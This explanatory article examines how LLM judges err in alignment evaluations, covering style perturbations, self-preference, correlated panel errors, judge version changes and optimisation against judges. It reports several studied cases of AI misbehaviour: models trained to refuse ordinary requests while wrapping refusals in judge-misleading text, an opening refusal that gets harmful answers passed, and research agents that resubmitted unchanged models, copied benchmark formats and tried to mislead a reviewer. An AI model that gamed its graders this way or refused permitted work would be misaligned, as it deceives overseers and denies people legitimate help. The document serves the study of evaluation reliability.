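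The researchers also edited records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks, which resemble the transcripts in a behavioural audit. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, missed 5 of 16 violations but wrongly flagged only 1 of 16 acceptable transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2 and wrongly flagged 4. With so few transcripts, this is only weak evidence that Opus errs towards leniency and Gemini towards strictness.

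A larger experiment by Zhou, Ye and colleagues, *Style Over Substance* (September 2026), gives a clearer answer. They added a fixed passage before or after each of 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals. They left the answers unchanged, so a judge that grades content should not change its verdict. The table shows how often a judge passed a harmful answer it had correctly flagged before one of two passages was added. The last column gives the share of answers on which the judge gave inconsistent verdicts when it graded the same text three times.

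| Judge | Opening refusal | Claim of educational purpose | Inconsistent on repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, shorter instructions | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The weakness persists in some judges and has almost disappeared in others, and it also depends on the instructions. GPT-4o-mini did far better with a short prompt to grade only the harmful content than with its longer original prompt, which already included a warning that an answer may refuse first and then give harmful details. A developer who finds this problem may be able to fix it by changing the prompt instead of the judge model.

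Additions that changed only the tone of an answer, such as disclaimers and moral reflections, had much smaller effects. They reversed about 2% of correct verdicts for GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4, and at most 0.6% for the other language-model judges. Some additions improved verdicts. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged ten harmful answers that it had missed before a disclaimer was put in front of them.

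The effect of the same opening refusal varied widely with which model wrote the answer and with the topic. The refusal changed 39% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on harmful answers from Vicuna-13B, an older open model, but only 8% on those from GPT-4. The figure was 46% for disinformation and zero out of 17 for malware and hacking.

If alignment training taught a model to refuse in its first sentence and then comply anyway, GPT-4o-mini with the original instructions would score the model as improved. For a model that fails 20% of the time, the measured failure rate would fall by nearly 4 percentage points.

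Zhou and colleagues used small and mid-sized judges to save money, and the answers being judged came from models two generations old. None of these experiments on style used the largest models of 2026 as judges, so the good results for Haiku and gpt-oss-safeguard are encouraging but may not hold for other judges.

Some other evidence is reassuring. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a Claude judge agreed closely with a human rater on which of 185 answers were unsafe (kappa 0.86). The answers were in English, Chinese or a mixture of the two, and the researchers describe the judge's reliability as stable across these groups. But with one rater and only 55 to 75 answers per group, they could have missed moderate differences.

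### Checking the judge on both models' answers

A developer can start by adding harmless phrases to the answers to be scored, running the judge again and counting the changed verdicts, a cheap test of the kind Zhou and colleagues recommend. Running the models for their whole study cost less than $10. Such a test can expose a bad judge before anyone labels an answer, but it covers only the phrases the developer thought of, and training may have changed the answers in some other way.

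The more reliable test is to label a random sample of answers from both the baseline and the trained model, including answers the judge passed. Raters should apply the same written rule to every answer without knowing which model wrote it. The developer can then compare both of the judge's error rates between the two models, overall and in each category with enough labels, and reuse the labels for PPI++.

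Suppose the judge flags 360 of the trained model's 2,000 answers and passes 1,640. To reduce labeling, the developer has people label a random 100 from each group, and must then weight the results by group size. They find 50 failures in the flagged sample, which suggests the judge caught about 180 failures in total, and none in the passed sample.

Up to 3% of the passed answers could still be failures, at 95% confidence. That would be about 49 missed failures, or a fifth of all failures. If people read 300 passed answers and found no failures, the judge could have missed at most about 8% of all failures. Reading more flagged answers would not narrow this range much, because all the missed failures are among the answers the judge passed.

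## Related judges, several judges and new versions

Error rates estimated from labelled answers apply only to the judge that graded them. Another judge would make different mistakes on the same answers, so the choice of judge can create a false improvement or hide a real one. The risk is greatest when the judge is related to the models it grades, or when a new version replaces it halfway through the comparison. Adding more judges gives only limited protection, because language models often make the same mistakes.

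### Judges that grade their own family

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, or those of closely related models, more than their quality deserves. A developer risks this bias when it uses its strongest model to grade the other models it trains.

If the judge favours the baseline and the trained model equally, much of the bias disappears when the developer subtracts one failure rate from the other. But training can upset this balance by making the model more like the judge. If the developer fine-tunes the rental assistant on answers that the judge wrote, the assistant may pick up the judge's errors about eviction law, and the judge will then pass those errors because it would make them itself. This lowers the judge's sensitivity, and therefore the reported failure rate, although the assistant is no better.

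A judge that is a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so counting how often it prefers them doesn't measure self-preference bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) makes this objection. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses the problem by comparing the score a judge gives its own answers with a separate "gold" judgment of their quality.

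Another explanation is that a model that can't solve a maths problem will also struggle to recognise the right solution, and may choose its own wrong answer by guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They take questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and measure how likely the judge is to prefer its own. Then they replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse, measure again, and count only the difference as self-preference.

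On a set of maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong solutions a 33% chance of winning and other models' wrong solutions 38%, so the 33% is not evidence that it favours its own work. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong solutions 54% and other models' 34%, a 20-point preference for its own, although this figure comes from only 20 problems.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the check to four earlier studies, covering 16 models and nine datasets, and report that it removed 90% of the measured self-preference on average. That average is somewhat inflated by reductions of more than 100%, which came from judges that favoured their own wrong answers less than other models' wrong answers. For Qwen2.5 72B, the reductions on maths, coding and general knowledge were between 60% and 69%. Larger models tended to keep more of their bias, and asking judges to reason step by step did not reliably reduce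 it.

Newer models give a more reassuring result. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rated selections made by themselves and other models. Seven rated their own selections higher on average, but the models that selected well also got high ratings from most other judges. An analysis of all ten judges found no significant self-preference on average. The estimates varied considerably between judges, however, so any particular judge could still favor its own selections. A selection may also carry less of a model's style than a full written answer.

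### Judges that share a model's mistakes

Choosing a judge from another company doesn't remove the problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that judges favour any model whose mistakes resemble their own. The researchers measured similarity with the same formula as kappa. Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies.

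Nine judges without an answer key then marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. Qwen2.5 72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama did better, with 51% correct against 41% for Qwen2.5 7B.

Across all the models, a judge's scores correlated strongly with how similar each model was to the judge (0.84 on average). Some of this is legitimate, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, and significant for every judge. The study can't prove that similarity causes the higher scores, but a plausible mechanism is that a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answer, so it marks a mistake it shares as correct. Giving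 the judge a statement of the relevant law might therefore help the rental developer more than using another company's model as the judge.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. If this continues, it will become harder to find a capable judge whose mistakes differ from those of the model under test.

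### Why voting adds so little

Many evaluators ask several judges and take the majority verdict. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%.

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and all err on the same answers, their majority is also right 80% of the time. Real panels fall between this case and one where the judges err independently. With a correlation of 0.4 between the judges' errors, a standard model of correlated votes gives a majority accuracy of about 82%.

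Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a similar correlation among nine judges from seven model families. In three of the four tasks, the judges assessed how short texts were related, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and the reference label was the majority verdict of 100 people. The fourth task used preference pairs from RewardBench.

| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for independent votes | Effective votes |
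|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

The last column gives the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

Nine judges with the MNLI correlation of 0.391 are worth about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number with that correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

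The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli used the reference labels to pick that judge. Some of the shared answers counted as errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

Mixing model families made little difference. On MNLI, the correlation between two judges' errors was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The highest was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. More complex ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between these judges and judges who err independently, except for one unstable method that helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

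*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation of about 0.21 among ten open models, which makes them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Evaluators who counted every vote as a separate observation would still understate the variance of the average vote by a factor of 2.85, so a nominal 95% interval would have only 75% coverage. Ten verdicts on each of 1,000 answers should therefore count as 1,000 observations.

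Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, formed juries by sampling the same judge several times on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges. Errors in repeated Qwen3 verdicts correlated at 0.94 to 0.97, so five votes gave barely more information than one. For MiniMax judges, the correlation was 0.66 to 0.71.

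The smallest Qwen3 judge was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a rise well within the margin of error. Five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%, because a majority vote reinforces the more common verdict and this judge was wrong more often than right. Majority voting would likewise lower accuracy on a type of failure that most judges on a panel overlook.

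When Yang and colleagues allowed for correlated errors, their predictions of jury accuracy on LLMBar were typically within 0.8 points of the observed figure, compared with 7.8 points when they assumed independence. Juries that mixed different judges also did worse than would be expected if the judges' errors were independent.

### When judges debate

Yang and colleagues also let pairs of judges argue for up to three rounds before giving a final verdict. Pairing the smallest Qwen3 judge with one of three much stronger judges raised accuracy by 29 to 32 points between the first round and the last. When both judges were strong, or came from the same family, the gain was 0.5 to 5 points.

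The large gains are less impressive when compared with the stronger judge's accuracy alone. A debate between Qwen3-4B and the much stronger GLM-5.1 ended with an accuracy of 89.7%, but GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% on its own, so a developer would have done as well by asking only GLM-5.1. Qwen3-4B may have deferred to the stronger judge.

Some of the gain may come from how the program handled unreadable verdicts rather than from the debate. If it couldn't read a judge's verdict in the first round, it recorded a vote for answer A. A judge that gave a readable verdict later could then appear to have changed its verdict. Yang and colleagues did not save the raw responses or a record of these failures, so they can't tell how often this happened, and they treat the result as only suggestive.

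### Agreement is not proof

An answer flagged by three judges seems more likely to be a real failure than one flagged by a single judge, but how much more likely depends on whether the judges' mistakes are independent. Suppose 2% of answers are failures, and each judge flags 90% of the failures and 10% of the other answers. If the judges err independently, 94% of the answers that all three flag are real failures. If they make identical mistakes, only 16% are, the same as for one judge.

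In Kohli's experiment, agreement among the judges was some evidence that they were right. On MNLI, the majority was right on 91% of the items where all nine judges agreed, and on 63% of the rest. But if the judges had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the items where they all agreed, rather than 9%.

Agreement was a much poorer guide in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the study of answers to jailbreak attacks. For some harmful requests, the four safety judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. The study also tested each judge on the answers that the other three had all misjudged. If errors were independent, each judge would do as well on these answers as on any others. Three of the judges had an overall accuracy of 51% to 59% but only 17% to 30% on these answers, so adding one of them to a mistaken panel would usually have added another wrong vote.

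A claimed improvement can fail in the same way. If cautious legal wording misleads three judges, all three will report that the rental assistant now helps with fewer unlawful evictions. Their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on one judge's quirks, but it doesn't rule out a shared mistake.

Developers can still use a panel if they treat its majority verdict as the verdict of one judge, and use human labels on both models' answers to estimate its sensitivity and false-positive rate. Extra labels are useful where the judges disagree, because many of the errors are there. People also need to check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, because only that will find the errors all the judges share.

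### Replacing the judge during a comparison

Replacing the judge between two measurements can make an unchanged model look better aligned. Suppose a developer scores the baseline in spring, and the provider updates the judge before the developer scores the trained model in autumn. Both versions of the judge correctly flag 90% of failing answers, but the new one wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers instead of 10%. If training changed nothing and 20% of answers still fail, the reported failure rate falls from 26% to 22%. Correcting both results with the spring error rates makes the error larger, because the baseline becomes 20% and the autumn result becomes (0.22 − 0.10) / 0.8 = 15%, a false improvement of 5 points instead of 4.

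Newer judges are not always stricter or more accurate than older ones. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. The table shows the accuracy of the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges.

| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (misleading pairs) | 46% | 68% |
| Chatbot Arena (human preferences) | 63% | 69% |
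| PandaLM (general pairs) | 78% | 77% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical answers) | 60% | 53% |

Moving up one size brought a clear gain only from 1.7B to 4B, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. Consecutive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points, and none of the differences was significant.

This doesn't make the MiniMax releases interchangeable in a before-and-after comparison. The tests compare how many verdicts go from wrong to right with how many go from right to wrong. If 50 verdicts change in each direction, accuracy stays the same, but the reported failure rate rises if most of those 100 changes are new flags.

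*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares the scores that old and new versions of three open models gave the same machine-learning research proposals. Because the proposals were the same, any change in the scores had to come from the judge. The last column shows how much more of the top-scoring 30% changed between versions than when the same version graded the proposals twice.

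| Change of judge | Average shift, in standard deviations | Extra change in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (interval includes zero) | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 14 points |

The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote a specific assessment of each. Gemma's scores shifted little on average, but the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highest. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4.

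A developer can't fix this with a formula that converts old scores into new ones. For Qwen and Gemma, the best straight-line conversion explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. Grading research proposals differs from spotting harmful answers, and the same Mistral update caused no such collapse when the judges reviewed code, so a developer would have to test a new version of a judge on the developer's own material.

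Updates to commercial judges are just as unpredictable. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates in essay grading, and all five changed how severely the judge marked. Some made it harsher and others more lenient, even within a model family. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, rose when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4, then fell with Sonnet 4.6.

These judges ran on a hosting platform where the same name can later refer to a different model, so a developer may not know that the judge has changed. Rewording the judge's instructions can have a similar effect. *Who Drifted* (2026) imitated an unannounced change of policy by keeping the same judge model but instructing it to choose the lower score when two seemed equally suitable.

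### Fine-tuned judges become out of date

A judge can also become less reliable without changing. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers by the same model. Some judges learned from the answers of older, weaker models and others from those of newer, stronger ones. There were nine judges of each kind, one for each combination of three base models and three training methods. A judge scored a point only if it chose correctly whichever answer came first.

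On competition maths problems, all nine judges trained on older models' answers did worse on newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Of the nine judges trained on the newer answers, eight did worse on the older ones. This suggests that unfamiliarity accounts for at least part of the drop, though stronger models might also make subtler mistakes that are harder for any judge to catch.

Retraining judges on newer models' answers improved their accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On older models' answers, the retrained judges ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better than the judges they would replace. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges did worse on questions that had not appeared in their training, by up to 10 points.

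In the rental developer's case, the trained assistant is the newer model. A judge fine-tuned on the baseline's answers may be less accurate on the trained assistant's answers, and keeping the same judge won't correct this. The developer can reasonably replace it with a retrained judge, as long as the new judge grades both models.

### Rescoring both models

A change of judge can be corrected for by running one fixed judge on the stored outputs of both models and on the calibration set. In the earlier example, the new judge would give both models a reported failure rate of 22%, so the false improvement would disappear. Correcting for the judge's error rates on the calibration set would then give each model's true failure rate, (0.22 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 20%.

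This requires no new human labels, because the labels depend on the answers and the written rule, not on which judge grades them. With 2,000 test answers and 200 labelled answers from each model, the developer would only have to run the judge 4,400 times. But the labelled answers must still come from both models.

Developers therefore need to save every prompt and answer, along with the judge's exact version, instructions, settings and raw responses. If they lose the baseline's answers but still have the baseline model, they can generate new ones. In a behavioural audit, they also have to use the same model to conduct the conversations each time. If that model changes, the baseline and the new model face different conversations, and rescoring the transcripts can't make the results comparable.

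An open judge model that the developer runs itself is easier to keep fixed than a hosted one. With a hosted judge, the developer can regularly rescore a small set of stored answers and look for score differences larger than those between two runs of the same version. Zhang and Yang suggest using at least 24 varied examples for this check, and more if the result is borderline.

If the old judge is still available, the developer can run both the old and new judges on both models' answers to see how much the result depends on the judge version. As with the margin, the developer should decide beforehand which version will determine the certificate.

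## Training and selecting models on the judge's score

Developers usually measure a judge's error rates on answers that nobody selected for their scores. Those rates stop applying once a developer trains a model to score well with the judge, or tries many models and keeps the one with the best score. Both processes favour answers the judge passes, including those it passes by mistake. Alignment training can change a model's style, and with it the judge's errors, even when the training doesn't use a judge. Optimising the score biases those errors in the model's favour.

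### How training finds the judge's mistakes

The baseline version of the rental assistant fails in 200 of 1,000 answers. The judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, passes 20 of those failures and 720 of the 800 acceptable answers. If training removes every kind of answer the judge flags and keeps the rest in the same proportions, the model's true failure rate falls from 20% to 2.7% (20 of every 740 answers), which is a large improvement.

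But the judge now reports no failures. Its sensitivity on the new model is zero, because the only failures left are ones it misses. If the developer applied the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates, the corrected failure rate would be (0 − 0.10) / 0.8 = −12.5%. A failure rate can't be negative, so the developer could at least tell that the error rates have changed.

Training can also make the model worse. The judge wrongly flags 10% of acceptable answers, so the model is rewarded for an honest answer only 90% of the time. If the judge always passes help with an unlawful eviction when it is written in cautious legal language, the model gets more reward on average for that help than for an honest answer. The model will learn to give such help more often, and the reported failure rate will fall while the true rate rises. This is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score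 without doing what the developer wanted the score to measure. Testing on new prompts won't reveal the problem if the same judge scores the answers.

### Picking the best of many candidates

A developer can also train many models without the judge and then keep the one the judge scores best. This optimizes less strongly against the judge than training on its scores does, since no model learns from them, but the chosen model's score will still overstate its alignment.

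Suppose a developer tries 150 equally good training methods, and each score is the same true value plus independent, normally distributed noise. The best score is below z standard deviations only if all 150 scores are. The probability of that is Φ(z)^150, where Φ(z) is the chance that a single score is below z. Setting this equal to one half gives

Φ(z) = 0.5^(1/150) = 0.9954, so z ≈ 2.6.

The highest-scoring of 150 equally good methods typically scores about 2.6 standard deviations of noise above their shared mean. This gap grows slowly with the number of methods, from 1.5 standard deviations for ten to 3.2 for a thousand.

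For the rental assistant, suppose that all 150 trained versions still fail 20% of the time and that the judge grades 200 answers from each. The expected reported failure rate is 26%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, so the version with the lowest reported rate will show about 18%. The judge would be expected to report the same rate for a model whose failures had really halved to 10%. If every version answers the same 200 prompts, an easy set of prompts lowers all their rates equally, so only the noise specific to each version creates differences between them.

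The developer can remove this kind of luck by testing the winner on new prompts, but a judge that happens to be lenient towards the winner will be lenient on those prompts too. Suppose the reported rates of the 150 versions vary for three independent reasons: real differences between them (a standard deviation of 2 points), differences in the judge's errors (1.6 points) and luck (3.1 points). The winner's reported rate would be almost 11 points below the average, with about 2.6 points from real differences, 1.7 from the judge's errors and 6.3 from luck. Testing on new prompts removes the 6.3 points, but the developer needs reference labels to separate the real improvement from the judge's errors.

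### Judges that reason, and models that mislead them

Many developers hope that a judge that reasons before giving a score will be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the reference judge and treated its scores from 0 to 9 as correct. They then fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores. Some of these models gave a score directly, while others reasoned first, and most of the reasoning models had been trained to imitate the reference judge's reasoning.

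Each small judge then supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns to give more of the kind that score well. The researchers trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) this way for up to 1,200 steps, and had gpt-oss-120b score the models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Agreement with the reference judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect), did not predict which small judges would produce high scores from it:

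| Small judge | Agreement | Trained models, as scored by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, direct score | 0.88 | reward hacking |
| Qwen3 14B, direct score, with a rubric for each prompt | 0.90 | reward hacking |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning, without imitation | 0.85 | reward hacking |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 0.86 | high scores |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 0.89 | high scores |

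When judges gave direct scores, most trained models eventually earned the maximum of 9 from the judge used to train them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, did not prevent it.

The reference judge also gave high scores to the models trained by reasoning judges that had imitated gpt-oss-120b. But when Liu and colleagues inspected 100 of the Llama model's answers, they found that it consistently refused ordinary requests, including one for a short essay about good habits, and surrounded its refusals with text that misled the judge into rating them highly. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to target this behaviour, but the judge still failed to detect it.

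The Llama model also misled a judge that was not used in its training. Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge in this test. The Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A version trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, about level with o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models in 2025.

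The experiment shows that a small model can learn to mislead much stronger judges, and that a second judge's approval may mean little when the training judge learned from that second judge. It doesn't show that every judge would be misled by the same answers. OpenAI built both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so the two may share weaknesses, and the models trained from Qwen did less well on Arena-Hard. The experiment also had no human labels beyond the researchers' own reading, though a person who read twenty of the answers would have noticed the refusals immediately.

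### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues' study of automated researchers, published in August 2026, is a useful test of how much a developer can certify after optimising a score. For each of ten alignment failures, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and received the model's scores on several benchmarks. The agents could see and build on each other's results.

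The agents never saw the test questions. A monitor rejected any method that used benchmark data or took training answers from a stronger model. Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents were told nothing about.

| Failure | Behaviour | Benchmarks optimised | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | giving in to a user's mistaken belief | SycophancyEval (two parts), ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench |
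| Jailbreaks | complying with a disguised harmful request | HarmBench, JailbreakBench (two attacks) | StrongREJECT |
| Prompt injection | obeying instructions hidden in data | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust (two parts) | InjecAgent |
| Power seeking | harmful or covert acts for needless advantage | MACHIAVELLI (power and harm), InstrumentalEval | other MACHIAVELLI games |
| Deception | stating what it knows to be false, under pressure | MASK (three parts) | DeceptionBench |
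| Hallucination | claims that the given source doesn't support | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits |
| Social bias | letting a person's group shape the text | reference letters, biographies, racial stereotypes | scenes built on WinoBias |
| Privacy violation | revealing personal information | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | the GDPR part of PrivaCI-Bench |
| Reward hacking | exploiting a stand-in for the real goal | choices about revealed scores, rubric tampering | MACHIAVELLI (reward against ethics) |
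| Concealing uncertainty | answering confidently without knowing | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, stated confidence, AbstentionBench | SciQ |

Most methods trained the model on example answers or on preferences between answers, and few used reinforcement learning. The benchmark scores therefore affected the models mainly through the agents' choice of methods. This still selects for high scores more strongly than picking from a fixed list of methods would, because each agent could adapt its next method to the last scores.

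Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the winning score on the optimised benchmarks is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150. The held-out benchmarks provide a retest to check for this bias, and the top method for each failure beat the untrained model on all ten. If the methods had no effect, the probability of ten wins out of ten would have been about one in a thousand.

Some held-out benchmarks were closer to the optimised ones than others. For prompt injection, the agents optimised for text tasks, while the held-out benchmark tested a model using tools. For power seeking, both benchmarks came from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-adventure games, and differed only in which games they used.

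For each failure, the researchers then picked the leading method with the best held-out score and applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The held-out gains persisted, which rules out that the agents had merely found one lucky training run on one small model.

### The behavioural audit

Models trained with the chosen methods were also tested with Petri, an open-source tool for behavioural audits that Anthropic released in October 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted the conversations as the auditor and, as the judge, scored the worst behaviour in each one from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every type of failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The larger models showed the same pattern.

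Nobody had used these audit scores to choose a method, so the audit is a better test than the held-out benchmarks, which had helped to pick the finalists. Its weakness is that Sonnet both wrote the scenarios and judged the transcripts. If Sonnet doesn't recognise some form of deception, it may fail both to write scenarios that provoke that deception and to flag it in transcripts.

For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from further down the rankings, with 100 conversations each. Lower scores are safer.

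| Method's rank on the optimised benchmarks | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods near the median achieved almost all of the improvement in the audit. The paper offers several explanations, including a limit on how safe such small models can become, and cautions that four methods per failure can't settle the question. Luck could also contribute, because a lucky benchmark score at the top of the rankings wouldn't carry over to the audit. For deception, the method near the bottom improved slightly on the benchmarks but did significantly worse than the untrained model in the audit, so a small benchmark gain is poor evidence of improvement.

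### Lucky re-runs and single benchmarks

The agents sometimes deliberately tried to exploit selection. After the runs, a monitor built from Claude models searched the records of all 1,601 methods and flagged 39, or 2.4%, for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Scoring the same model five times and keeping the best result raises the score by an average of 1.2 standard deviations of the scoring noise. In ten cases the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer of its proposal (some cases fall into more than one group).

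Only one flagged attempt ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported method. That attempt was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked. The monitor is itself an automated judge, so the 39 cases are only those it detected. The agents weren't trying hard to hide what they were doing, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent could evade such a monitor.

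Using several benchmarks mattered more. When a team optimised only for the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed the gap by 2.0% on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

The researchers repeated the test with three teams working on jailbreaks, each optimising a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its own benchmark, but each team's winning method barely changed the average score on the benchmarks that team had not optimised. Methods could also score well on a single benchmark by refusing indiscriminately. On StrongREJECT, the methods that the researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 95% of the gap, while the accepted ones closed 43%.

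The scores alone can't show whether the lost gains came from judge errors or from real but very narrow improvements. Either way, a developer who reported only the benchmark used for optimisation would have claimed a large reduction in jailbreaks that did not extend to other tests of the same failure.

### Which claims the study supports

The study gives good evidence that the reported gains hold on new prompts, because they appeared on benchmarks the agents had not optimised for and in newly invented scenarios. It gives some evidence about new task domains and much less about the judges' accuracy.

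Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. They checked that the reference labels were right and that the responses showed the intended behaviour rather than confusion about the task. This can expose a badly broken benchmark, but a scorer that judged all 25 responses correctly could still have an error rate as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. When an original scorer was too slow, as HarmBench's fine-tuned classifier was, they allowed a stronger judge that reproduced its grading. That judge may also reproduce the original scorer's mistakes.

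This validation took place before the agents began, so it couldn't include answers from the models the agents trained, and it gives no evidence that the judges were equally accurate on the untrained and trained models. The description of the audits lists the scenarios, rubrics and models used, but includes no comparison of Sonnet's scores with human ratings.

Indirect evidence suggests that the reported differences are real. Some benchmarks used fixed scoring rules that a cautious tone can't bias, such as matching an answer or comparing the probabilities of two options. If the gains were only judge errors, similar errors would have to appear on benchmarks with different scorers and again in the audit. That seems unlikely for all ten failures, so the best methods probably did reduce most of them. The size of each reduction is much less certain, and shared errors could plausibly explain the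 gain on any single failure judged mainly by language models.

The study's check on general ability was also weak. It disqualified a method only if the trained model's confidence interval fell entirely below the untrained model's, which required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and all ten passed. The check was not a non-inferiority test with a small margin, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that ability is unchanged.

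### When the audit becomes the target

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. This time the agent optimised the model's alignment score on Petri itself. Over about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with around 2,400 examples, brought the score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

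This result does not show that the agent achieved most of what full alignment training does. Petri was an independent test in the main experiments, but here the winner was chosen from more than 50 attempts by its Petri score. The released model's score may not be entirely independent either, since Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, but assessment probably affects a score far less than 60 hours of optimisation does. This run did not optimise for the public benchmarks, so they could serve as the independent test. The paper says that the result covers only the ten failures, not alignment overall.

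Optimising a model for its audit score can reward refusing harmless requests. Twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour, as scored by Petri, in the open model GLM-4-32B, and another twelve did the same for Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers rejected any version that refused clearly more harmless requests than the original model. The best accepted version of GLM scored 21.6. Every version that scored better failed the refusal check, including the top one at 48.0.

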